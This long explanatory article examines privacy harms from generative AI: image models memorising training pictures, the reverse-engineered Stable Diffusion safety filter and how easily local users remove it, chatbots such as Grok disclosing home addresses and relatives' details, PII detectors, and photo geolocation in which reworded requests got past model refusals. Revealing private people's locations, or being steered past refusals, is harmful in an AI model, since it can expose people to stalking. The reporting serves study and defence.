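| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney (built on version 1) | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| RealisticVision (built on version 1) | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

Exact copies almost vanished in version 2, but nearly half the template copies remained. A program that compares whole pictures does not flag advertisements as duplicates when they differ only in the carpet. The counts for the last four models are probably too low, because Webster tested them with prompts chosen for Stable Diffusion and tried only about 100 on Midjourney.

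Removing duplicates may not fully explain the drop in copying. Later releases also used a different text encoder, the part that converts the prompt into numbers, and Kim and No (2026) argue in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that this mattered. The encoder in version 1 always fills 77 positions, padding shorter prompts with repeats of the end-of-text marker. Each marker carries a summary of the whole prompt, so a short prompt's summary is repeated dozens of times, which makes the model more likely to reproduce a memorised picture. Every memorised prompt that earlier researchers had reported was shorter than 40 tokens.

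Version 2.1 fills the empty positions with something else. When Kim and No made a similar change to version 1.4, without retraining it, copying fell too. This is good evidence that the filler matters, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement in version 2 came from the filler and how much from removing duplicates.

Two experiments tested how removing duplicate training pictures affects copying. Nasr and colleagues trained a small model on 50,000 tiny pictures and found copies of 1,280 of them among about a million outputs. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained again, the number fell to 986, a drop of 23%. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, reports a much larger effect. Removing near-duplicates reduced potential copies fivefold in small models trained for the test. The developers had searched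 among the 350,000 most duplicated pictures, where removing duplicates should help most. Nasr and colleagues had also predicted that removing duplicates would work better on large collections.

Developers still remove duplicates from training data. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), which describes a recent image model, reports discarding about 20% of the candidate training pictures as near-duplicates, partly to reduce memorisation. Removing duplicates cannot protect a picture that appears only once, like the three that Imagen reproduced. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single training example, would in principle protect those too, but training failed every time Nasr and colleagues tried it.

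### Catching copies as they form

A provider can also look for copying while the model is generating an image. At each step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, with the user's prompt and with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Wen and colleagues found that this difference is unusually large for memorised prompts. They tested it as a warning sign on 500 prompts known to produce copies and 2,000 that they assumed did not, with the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%.

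The method caught 76% of the memorised prompts after the first step of generating a single image, which took 0.2 seconds. It caught 94.4% after ten steps, and 98.8% with 32 images per prompt. An older method, which generates several images and checks whether they look alike, caught 52.3% with 16 finished images and took about 40 seconds.

Memorised prompts are so rare that most flags would still be wrong. If one prompt in 3,200 were memorised, as in the 2023 study, only about 3% of the flags from the best version of the method would be right. That share would probably be lower for ordinary users' prompts, since the study used the captions most likely to produce copies. But a false flag needn't inconvenience the user much, because the provider can adjust the prompt and generate another picture instead of refusing.

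Blocking particular words is cruder. Midjourney, a commercial image service, banned prompts containing "Afghan" to stop its model from imitating a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, but Wen and colleagues note that the model could still recreate the photograph.

The most direct check is to compare each generated picture with the training pictures, much as GitHub's filter compares code. This requires access to the training data, and comparing every colour value with those of 160 million pictures takes a lot of computing. Searching by CLIP vectors is much faster. Webster searched LAION that way, but the method failed to confirm some obvious copies because the model had cropped or slightly distorted them. Pixel distance can also produce false matches. When Nasr and colleagues compared their small model's outputs with all its training pictures, nearly all the matches within a distance of 0.05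 were blue skies and green landscapes. They got better results by checking whether an output was much closer to one training picture than to the next most similar ones.

Researchers have also tried to steer the model away from copies without stopping generation, but it is difficult to do this without losing what the user asked for. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, spread the model's attention more evenly over the words of the prompt in the early steps, then strengthen the influence of those words throughout. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, one setting of their method reduced the average similarity to the training pictures to 0.23, the same as a rival method that changes the starting noise. Pictures made with their method matched the prompts slightly better (0.273 against 0.265).

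### Newer image and video models

The count of 109 copies is for a model from 2022, and no equally thorough count exists for the models that replaced it. In a paper published in October 2026, Joo and colleagues still tested their method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 and on DeepFloyd IF. Kim and No wrote in 2026 that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, another widely used model, for memorisation.

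More recent measurements cover other kinds of image model, including some that build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) recovered 698 training pictures from one of these, called VAR, with 5,000 generations. They also recovered 36 from a second model and five from a third. The paper contrasts the 5,000 generations with the 175 million images of the 2023 study. The comparison is uneven because Kowalczuk and colleagues gave the model part of each training picture to complete, while the earlier researchers supplied only captions. An outsider who doesn't already have part of a picture could not recover it this way.

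Another risk arises when people adapt a model to a particular person, object or style by training it further on a few pictures, then share it online. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, recovered about 20% of the added pictures in most cases by comparing such models with the originals, a much higher rate than for Stable Diffusion itself. The added pictures may well be of the owner's friends or family. Removing duplicates would not help, because there may be only ten pictures.

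The most direct test of video models found little copying. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven text-to-video models with 1,000 captions from a collection of clips that many such models are trained on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between generated and training frames was about 0.24, compared with about 0.7 in an earlier test of image models. No model reproduced its training clips pixel by pixel, but VideoCrafter2 sometimes added watermarks from copyrighted footage.

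This result does not rule out rare copies. At Stable Diffusion's rate of one in 3,200 captions, a test of 1,000 captions would most likely find none. Averages can also hide copies because, according to *VidLeaks* (2026), video models tend to memorise distinctive frames rather than whole clips. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) did find training clips in the output of an earlier model.

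### The safety checker of 2022

Stable Diffusion came with an output filter designed to block explicit pictures, not copied ones. Its developers did not document how the filter worked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked this out from the public code.

Once the model has finished a picture, the filter uses CLIP to turn it into a vector. CLIP learned from pictures and their captions, so a picture's vector tends to point in a similar direction to the vector of a text that describes it. The filter holds 17 fixed vectors, each made from a word or phrase for something it should block, and calculates the cosine similarity between the picture and each of them:

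$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers. The bottom is the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold, and if the picture's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image.

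Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example. Suppose the picture's vector is (2, 3, 6) and the vector for "nudity" is (6, 3, 2). Both have length 7, since 4 + 9 + 36 = 49. The top of the fraction is 12 + 9 + 12 = 33, so the similarity is 33/49, or about 0.67. If the threshold for nudity is 0.70, the picture passes the filter.

The filter also has three "special care" vectors. If the picture is close to any of these, the filter lowers the thresholds for the other 17. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 would block the picture.

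The developers had published the vectors but not the words behind them, so Rando and colleagues tried long lists of likely words until the vectors matched. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts described children. The developers said they had hidden the words to spare users from explicit language. Rando and colleagues replied that, because of this, people who built apps on the model could not tell what the filter covered.

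#### What the list left out

The filter's list of concepts had no entry for violence or gore, and the filter let through violent pictures, including ones of children. It also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited at the time on its own image generator, DALL·E. A portrait copied from the training data would pass too, because the filter compared pictures only with the concepts on its list. The filter even missed some of the sexual images it was meant to block.

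The filter also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts. The sample is small, but it shows how a filter built on another model's vectors can pick up unintended associations.

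#### Filters on a user's own computer

When a company hosts an image generator, every picture passes through the company's filter before it reaches the user. A person who downloads Stable Diffusion has both the model and the filter, and the model works without the filter. The first copies that Stability AI gave to researchers ran without it, and the developers added it only three days before the public release. Anyone who can edit the program can remove the filter, and can also remove the methods for catching copies during generation. The company can't see what the user generates, so it can't monitor or ban the account.

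The filter is still useful for people who want it, such as a developer who runs the model behind an app for children. Rando and colleagues argued that, for everybody else, removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably work much better than any output filter. Users can't switch off this protection, although the personalised models show that people can teach a model new subjects with a handful of pictures.

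Developers also cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. OpenJourney and RealisticVision, which others built from Stable Diffusion 1, kept reproducing its memorised photographs after version 2 had mostly stopped doing so.

Downloadable video models had even less protection when Potter and colleagues tested them in 2025. The four they tested had no filters and refused none of 780 harmful requests, and they produced harmful videos for 24% to 36% of them. Amazon's Nova Reel, which runs on the company's own servers, did so for 10%. Hosting a model lets a company filter it but doesn't guarantee that the filtering works well. Pika, another hosted service, refused about 3% of the requests and produced harmful videos for 40%, more than any of the downloadable models.

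## Chatbots that give out phone numbers and home addresses

A chatbot can give out someone's phone number or home address in three ways. It can reproduce one that it memorised in training, fetch one from a web page, or give a wrong number that happens to be a stranger's. The answers look similar, so people often can't tell which of these happened. Reporters documented a series of such answers in 2025 and 2026. Some came from the web, others have no agreed explanation, and none has been confirmed as memorisation.

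### Home addresses from the web

On November 29, 2025, Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, posted a photograph on X of his vandalised front lawn. Another user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, where the lawn was, and Grok publicly replied with a street address. According to X's count, more than 1.3 million people had seen the reply by the time Wilkins reported it for the news site Futurism in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*. (To doxx people is to publish their private details without their consent.) Street-level pictures of the address seemed to show the same yard. Nobody outside xAI knows how Grok got the address. It may not have needed the photograph, since Portnoy's post said the house was his.

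Futurism then gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who are not famous, with requests as simple as a name and the word "address". Harrison Dupré reported the results in December 2025 in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of them, a former home address for seven and a work address for four. In about a dozen cases it returned details of other people, often a list of people with similar names and where they supposedly lived. It flatly refused only once. It also volunteered phone numbers, email addresses and the names of relatives, including children. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests. xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions.

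Ten out of 33 is 30%, but the sample is small. Even if Futurism had picked the names at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 47%. The wrong answers are dangerous too, because they could send a stalker to an unrelated person's home.

At least some of these addresses came from the web. Futurism's screenshots show Grok citing a data broker, a company that collects and sells people's details. Sherman (2026) pointed this out in *Dear Chatbots*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group.

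Grok's filters may have been working as designed. xAI's model card for Grok described filters that reject certain classes of harmful request, but Harrison Dupré found that the list did not mention stalking or personal information. Only the terms of service prohibited violating a person's privacy. The filter that came with Stable Diffusion similarly had no entry for violence. Adding stalking and personal information to Grok's list would help, though a filter would still have to distinguish whether "John Lewis address" refers to a man or to the British department store.

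In May 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that students at the University of Washington had used AI to obtain a colleague's phone number and a professor's home address. The students, Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026). A correct number alone is not enough to tell whether a chatbot looked it up or memorised it.

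The article prompted Matt Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, to ask five chatbots for his own phone number. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave him a number and a home address that had both been his until a few years before, apparently taken from a PDF of a freedom-of-information request he made in 2016. When he asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him one for a different Matt Novak. Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok refused to give his number, and Grok still refused when he said it was a matter of life and death.

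Grok's and ChatGPT's results were the reverse of those in Futurism's test five months earlier. Both companies may have changed their systems, but the tests also differed. Futurism asked for the home addresses of private people, while Novak, a journalist with a long public record, asked for his own phone number. Grok also recognised that he was asking about himself. One person's test of one name is weak evidence of how often a chatbot gives out private details.

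Chatbots can also refuse one request but answer a closely related one. Gemini would not give Novak's number, but when he typed in a number that he gives out freely and asked whose it was, Gemini correctly named him. The other four chatbots would not identify him from the number. Sherman asked four chatbots for "someone's home address" without giving a name, and they all declined. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could look. Gemini immediately named several people-search sites. ChatGPT at first described only the types of source, but named ten data brokers when he asked for them.

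### Wrong numbers that belong to somebody

In other cases, the user wanted to contact a business and the chatbot supplied a private person's number. In June 2025, Meta's assistant on WhatsApp gave such a number to a man in Britain who had asked for a train company's contact details, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents. Novak mentions a software developer in Israel, from the MIT Technology Review article, who started getting customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number.

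The fullest account, *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono...* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), describes a 39-year-old Spanish engineer who gave only his first name, Fernando. In August 2026, an angry customer of an online pharmacy wrote to him to demand a refund. When he explained that he was a private individual, she apologised and sent a screenshot of Gemini Flash, a Google model, giving his number as the pharmacy's. Other people contacted him about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and a car wash. By October, he had received at least eight such calls or messages. When he could find out the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, but ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian cook looking for work at a restaurant.

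One woman also lost some of her privacy when she mistook Fernando for a clinic and sent him her name, her photograph and a question about a gynaecological treatment. A filter on the chatbot's output could not have caught this disclosure, because she made it on WhatsApp after the chatbot had answered.

Nobody has established why the models gave out Fernando's number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports the explanations offered to the newspaper *El País*. Google said that the model might have hallucinated the number, or made it up. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher in Valencia and Cambridge, also thought this possible, and noted that the digits language models generate are not perfectly random, so some combinations recur. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, suggested instead that the number had once appeared on business pages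 that ended up in the training data. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that a company had it before him.

Pure chance is an unlikely explanation. About 100 million possible Spanish mobile numbers begin with a 6. If a model picked evenly among them, it would have to give out about 800 million numbers before any one person could expect to appear in eight answers, so something must make Fernando's number much more likely to appear than others. A tendency to favour certain digits could do that. But ChatGPT gave the number too, and it is easier to see how two companies' models could have learned from the same old web page than how they could share that tendency. An ordinary Google search for the number found nothing, but a page can vanish from the web after a model has memorised it, as happened with some of the text that GPT-2 reproduced. If Petrini is right, the models memorised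 the number and copied it correctly, but it was years out of date.

### How detectors of personal information work

A provider could run every answer through a personal-information detector before showing it to the user. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares three types of detector.

The simplest type of filter looks for patterns, such as three digits, a hyphen, three more digits, another hyphen and four digits for an American phone number. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so a program can also reject most strings of digits that merely have the right length. Phone numbers have no such digit, so the filter can't tell a real number from an invented one that fits the pattern.

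Names have no fixed format, so detectors find them with a named-entity model, which has learned from labelled text to recognise people, organisations and places by the words around them. It can learn that "Jordan" is a person in "Jordan rang back" and a country in "flights to Jordan". Microsoft's free tool Presidio combines such a model with patterns and gives every match a score. A pattern match gets 0.85 or 1.0, depending on whether a check like the one for card numbers succeeds, and whoever runs the tool sets the minimum score. *Hardening x402* (2026) warns that these scores are rules of thumb, so 0.85 does not mean that 85% of such matches are right.

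The remaining type is a general language model instructed to pick out the personal information in a text. It can look for kinds of information that nobody has written a pattern for. *Mind the Gap* used a small version of the Chinese model Qwen, which an organisation could run on its own machines.

In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free detector that started as a language model and now labels text instead of writing it. It labels each token with one of eight categories of private information and the token's position within the item, or marks it as outside every category. In "call Ana Ruiz today", it would label "Ana" as the beginning of a name, "Ruiz" as the end, and the other words as outside any category.

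#### Published accuracy

Researchers usually rate detectors by F1, a single score that combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is low if either of the two is low. A detector that flags every word has perfect recall but a poor F1.

Privacy Filter scores 96% on a public test set called PII-Masking-300k, according to *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, a summary of OpenAI's announcement. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports much lower results from an outside test, with 61.9% precision and 62.7% recall on 100 artificial examples that came with the detector. Dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms, and non-English addresses were the largest source of misses. (The paper gives an F1 of 58.7%, but its precision and recall yield 62.3%.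 The researchers may have averaged the score differently.) A hundred examples built from seven templates are weak evidence, but the misses matter for a chatbot with users in every country.

Scores for older methods vary even more. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), fixed rules found email addresses with an F1 of 100% and bank cards with 95.5%. In *PIIBench* (2026), which merges many test sets, Presidio had the best F1 of the ready-made systems, at only 13.9% overall and 12.8% for email addresses. Email addresses are no harder to recognise in one test than in another, so much of the gap probably comes from the tests. For example, if one of the merged sets never labelled email addresses, a detector would lose marks for finding them there.

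Test sets are also full of personal information, while most chatbot conversations contain little. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) notes that detectors with good test scores can still flag a lot of harmless traffic. It therefore compares the detectors' recall after adjusting each one to wrongly flag 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations.

#### A shop's line and a private mobile

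Better recognition would not have helped Fernando. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The pharmacy's number is 555-0142." The number may be the pharmacy's, as the user wanted, or it may belong to a private person, who will start getting calls from the pharmacy's customers. A detector that reads only the sentence cannot distinguish these cases, and if it blocks both, the chatbot can no longer give anyone a shop's phone number.

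Privacy Filter uses the surrounding words to tell public-facing information from private, according to *OpenAI Unveils Privacy Filter as Local Source Solution to AI Data Leaks*. This should help with a sentence like "my sister's mobile is 555-0142". It could do harm when a chatbot wrongly presents a private person's number as a pharmacy's, because a detector that relies on that description will let the number through.

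A provider would do better to check the number against an outside source. Before giving a business's number, the chatbot could look for a page that lists it under that business's name, and say that it couldn't find a number if there is no such page. Since a search for Fernando's number found nothing, this check would probably have spared him most of the calls. It would not protect the people in Futurism's test, because a data broker's page would confirm that the address was right and make the chatbot more likely to give it out. For private people, the chatbot has to refuse based on what the user is asking for, however good the source is.

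### Blocking a name

A cruder method is to stop the chatbot from writing a particular person's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and within days it let ChatGPT write the name again.

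Some of the other names were probably blocked because ChatGPT had made false claims about the people. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted in a bribery case that he had helped to expose. Turley, an American law professor, had written about a sexual harassment allegation that ChatGPT invented against him. Blocking a name reliably prevents the chatbot from repeating such a story. The names caused no errors for developers who used OpenAI's models directly, so the filter was evidently in the ChatGPT app, and the models could still produce the names.

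Blocking a name to protect one person also affects everyone else who has it. If an office manager had asked ChatGPT to sort a staff list that included an employee called David Faber, the answer would have stopped at his name. The block also removes accurate information about the person who wanted it, such as a summary of his published work. Outsiders could also use the filter to interrupt ChatGPT, since a document containing one of the names could make it stop partway through an answer.

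A name block would not have helped Fernando, because the answers that led strangers to contact him did not contain his name. Blocking his number would work better. It would stop the number from appearing whether a model had memorised or invented it, and would affect hardly anybody else. The filter would also have to recognise the number with different spacing or a country code, which is not difficult. Google and OpenAI would need to keep his number on file, but he would presumably accept that.

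### Whether repeating a public record is a leak

Companies have some grounds for saying that a chatbot leaks nothing when it repeats a published address. Novak recalls that American cities used to deliver a book to every home listing almost everybody's phone number and address, and people thought this entirely normal. He considers privacy a social construct and thinks expectations have changed. Harrison Dupré acknowledges that data brokers' sites generally don't violate US federal privacy law, though she describes them as a legal grey area.

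Sherman argues that putting a record online changes what it is. Finding someone's address in a paper record meant knowing roughly where they lived, visiting a government office, completing paperwork and perhaps waiting. A data broker's customer needs only a name, and perhaps an approximate age, to buy the address from anywhere for a few dollars or less. He writes that abusers have used these services for decades to find, stalk and even murder people, mostly women, and that people planning political violence now use them too. He blames the brokers first but also criticises AI companies for lobbying to keep the right to collect anything "publicly available".

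The phone book is a weaker precedent for these chatbots than it seems. Each book covered one area, so a reader had to know which area to look in. People could ask the phone company to leave them out, and the book didn't list their children or previous addresses. Some of the people Futurism's reporters asked Grok about had no such protection, and Grok combined data brokers' records with social media, workplace websites and school records.

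People still disagree about how much a refusal achieves when the address is for sale elsewhere. A determined stalker will find the broker without a chatbot's help. But brokers' sites are cluttered and hard to use, as Harrison Dupré notes, and some people who would type a name into a chatbot in a moment of anger would not work through several such sites and pay, though nobody seems to have measured how many. Refusing does fairly little harm, since somebody with a good reason to write to an acquaintance can usually ask for the address.

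### What the person named can do

People in the European Union have the strongest rights on paper. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them ask a company to correct or erase their personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. Petrini told *El País* that Fernando could use these rights to have Google and OpenAI remove his number. If a company refuses, the person can complain to a national regulator, which can order changes and impose fines.

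Complaints about ChatGPT have moved slowly. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI had said it could not correct the date, or block it without blocking everything else about the person. The Austrian regulator passed the case to Ireland's, which received it in September 2024 and was still handling it in March 2025. That month noyb filed another complaint, in Norway, for a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. The same answer correctly gave his home town and number of children. The GDPR sets no deadline for deciding such complaints, so someone getting calls from strangers every week can't count on a quick ruling.

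Neither case involved a phone number, which should be easier to deal with. OpenAI would only need to stop one string of digits from appearing, not correct what the model has learned. Proving that a chatbot is giving out the number may be harder. Fernando learned where his callers had got his number only when they told him, and he said his main worry was not knowing who else might receive it.

When a chatbot fetches an address from the web, asking the chatbot's provider to remove it doesn't take down the original page, so other chatbots can still find it. The person has to ask the data brokers to delete it, and there are hundreds of them. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send a single deletion request to all the brokers registered in the state, and the brokers had to start processing these requests in August. However, the law exempts information from public records, the source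 of many home addresses.

Companies such as DeleteMe charge a fee to send removal requests to data brokers. DeleteMe has also given the press figures on customers' complaints about chatbots. These figures are poor evidence of how common the problem is, because the complaints come from people worried enough to pay for removal, and DeleteMe profits when more people worry.

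## Finding where a photograph was taken

Phones often store GPS coordinates in the photographs they take. Removing this metadata hides the coordinates, but the picture itself can still reveal the location. In April 2025, users of OpenAI's new model o3 found that it could often work out from the scenery alone where they had taken a photograph. Unlike an address that a chatbot looks up by name, a location inferred from a picture may not already be written down anywhere.

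In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) describes asking o3 to locate a photograph of a road, a house and some hills, which he had taken from a bar in El Granada, a small town in California. o3 spent nearly seven minutes cropping and enlarging parts of the photograph. Its first guess, Cambria, was about 200 miles off, but its next was the right area. Willison later learned that ChatGPT had given o3 his approximate location. However, o3 also gave convincing answers for photographs he had taken thousands of miles away, in Madagascar and Buenos Aires.

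AI models could identify where a photograph was taken before this ability drew much attention. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos*, the news site TechCrunch found that GPT-4o, an earlier model, gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not.

PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new models could help with accessibility, research and emergency response. The company said that it had trained them to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, that it had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and that it monitored for abuse. These measures do not clearly cover a user who uploads an ordinary street scene and asks where it is.

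### Clues, knowledge and search

No single clue in Willison's picture identified El Granada, but combining the clues left few possible places. The number plate suggested California, the poppies and grey sky suggested the coast, and the low cottages and green hills suggested a few small towns. The model supplies the background knowledge that connects such clues to places.

For *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025), three people read the reasoning of four models and found this pattern in 98% of the answers. The models' most common clues included building styles, plants, number plates, street signs and the design of rubbish bins. In one test, o3 named a particular church in the Chinese city of Suzhou. When the researchers covered a steel cross in the picture, o3 could name only the city. But covering the main clue in a photograph of Cleveland made no difference, because o3 found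 the place from the waterfront and the railway tracks.

Web search lets a model check its guesses and find details it didn't learn in training. o3 located 17 of 50 street-level pictures from around the United States to within 564 metres when it could search the web, and eight when it couldn't.

### 500 photographs from California

The main test in *Doxing via the Lens* used 500 photographs that the researchers took with iPhones in and around six Californian cities. They posed for many of the pictures themselves, imitating what people post on social media. They sorted the photographs by what a correct location would expose:

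- Level 1 shows an identifiable person away from home, so the location reveals where that person was at one moment.
- Level 2 shows a home or the area right beside it, with no identifiable person as the subject.
- Level 3 shows an identifiable person at a home.

A separate group of 46 pictures showed the surroundings mainly in reflections, for instance on a car door. The researchers took the idea from the case of a Japanese singer whose stalker found her address from a reflection in her eyes. They took no photographs inside private homes, so the study doesn't measure how much a bedroom selfie reveals.

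They tested 13 models, counting Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 twice because each was tested with and without extended reasoning. For comparison, they recruited 268 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. These people could search the internet but had less than six months' experience locating photographs.

#### The GLARE score

A model that answers only the easiest questions can have a tiny average error, so Luo and colleagues devised a score, GLARE, that combines how often a model answers with how close it gets. It measures information in bits, where one bit halves the area that somebody would have to search:

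$$\text{GLARE} = H + v\,\log_2\frac{A}{\pi\, d_{\text{median}}\, d_{\text{mean}}}$$

Here $v$ is the share of photographs for which the model gives an address that the researchers can check, $A$ is the Earth's land area (148 million square kilometres), and the two distances are the median and mean errors in kilometres. The term $H = -v\log_2 v-(1-v)\log_2(1-v)$ adds at most one bit for the pattern of answers and refusals.

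The people had a median error of 37.2 km and a mean error of 140 km, which gives a search area of about 16,400 square kilometres. That is one 9,000th of the Earth's land, or 13.1 bits. They answered 99.1% of the time, which lowers this to 13.0, and $H$ adds 0.1. (The published scores are these values multiplied by 100.)

A model can earn the score's extra bit by refusing half the photographs at random, even though this reveals nothing about where anyone is. Because all the photographs came from California, a model that always answered would earn about 8.5 bits for recognising the state.

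#### Results

These results are for a single guess without web search. California's privacy law sets the limit for "precise geolocation", which it treats as sensitive data, at 564 metres.

| | Answered | Median error | Within 564 m | GLARE (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% | 17.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 6.1 km | 13.8% | 16.5 |
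| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% | 16.3 |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% | 16.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% | 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.0% | 30.0 km | 5.3% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% | 3.9 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that most of the models outperformed the people. With one guess, only four of the 13 models beat the people on GLARE. Eight beat them on the share of photographs placed within 564 metres, though GPT-4o's lead was negligible. The best models were clearly better than an untrained person, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro placed only one photograph in five within 564 metres. Allowing GPT-5 three guesses raised its share from 17.4% to 22.0%.

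Claude and GPT-4o scored low mainly because they seldom gave an address. But when the researchers reworded the request, GPT-4o answered 74% of the photographs it had previously left unanswered, and Claude Opus 4 answered 94%. Most of the new answers were not very precise. Claude Opus 4 placed only 4% of those photographs within 564 metres of where they were taken.

The models did worse on the photographs that posed the greatest privacy risk. The share they placed within 564 metres of the true location was 11.1 percentage points lower at Level 2 than at Level 1, and another 2.8 points lower at Level 3. For reflections, the share was only 3.5%. One likely reason is that suburban houses resemble each other more than city centres do. But on the 50 pictures from around the country, all Level 3, the models averaged 19.6%. Those pictures came from Google Street View, so some of the models may have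 seen them in training.

### Weaker and newer results

*Mission* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a study of earlier models, is much less alarming in tone. It found that general-purpose models had some ability to locate photographs, but that their accuracy was "often low". The researchers' own system, which guided a model's reasoning, placed 28.7% of photographs within 1 km of where they were taken. The two studies' findings differ less than their tones suggest, because a tool that finds the right neighbourhood one time in five is unreliable for any single photograph, but a stalker may have dozens of pictures of the same person to try.

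In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in October and November 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash located 24.3% of 4,536 photographs from the sharing site Flickr to within 1 km, and 41.0% to within 25 km. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 17.2% and 29.0%. We can't tell from these figures how much models have improved since 2025, because the studies used different photographs.

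The same study found a flaw in how researchers measured this ability. Specialised location programs compare a new picture with a large collection of pictures with known locations. In four of the five standard tests that Jiang and colleagues examined, most of the test pictures came from photographers who also had pictures in that collection. A program could therefore do well by recognising a person's camera and habits instead of the place. The leading specialised program placed 32.7% of the Flickr photographs within 1 km. After Jiang and colleagues removed the test photographers' other pictures from its collection, the figure fell to 12.1%, and the two general-purpose models moved into first and second place. Older rankings had therefore understated the risk from general-purpose chatbots relative to specialised programs.

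The researchers also checked whether the chatbots were repeating coordinates memorised along with the Flickr photographs. If so, many guesses should have been almost exactly right. Only about 0.5% fell within 10 metres, so the chatbots were mostly inferring the location.

Such a score can be misleading. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 7.0% of 5,000 street-view pictures within 1 km of their true location, but 274 of the pictures (5.5%) had readable coordinates printed on them. The model probably got most of its hits by reading these coordinates.

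A model's median error can be far smaller than its mean error. *Not Where You Think* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, using a purpose-built search procedure, had a median error of 9 km but a mean of 521 km. Someone who acts on a single guess will usually go to roughly the right area, but occasionally to the wrong continent. Untrained people can do much worse than the model. In *GeoAgent* (2026), which let models explore their surroundings, Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the human reference.

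### Why a filter on the answer sees nothing wrong

The answer "This looks like Half Moon Bay, California" contains only an ordinary place name, so a filter that checks only that text can't distinguish a tourist sorting old pictures from a man looking for a former partner.

Luo and colleagues ran one test in which the filter was also shown the photograph and the question. This should have helped, but the filter, Meta's Llama Guard 4 safety classifier for text and images, labelled every case safe, including photographs of people at their homes.

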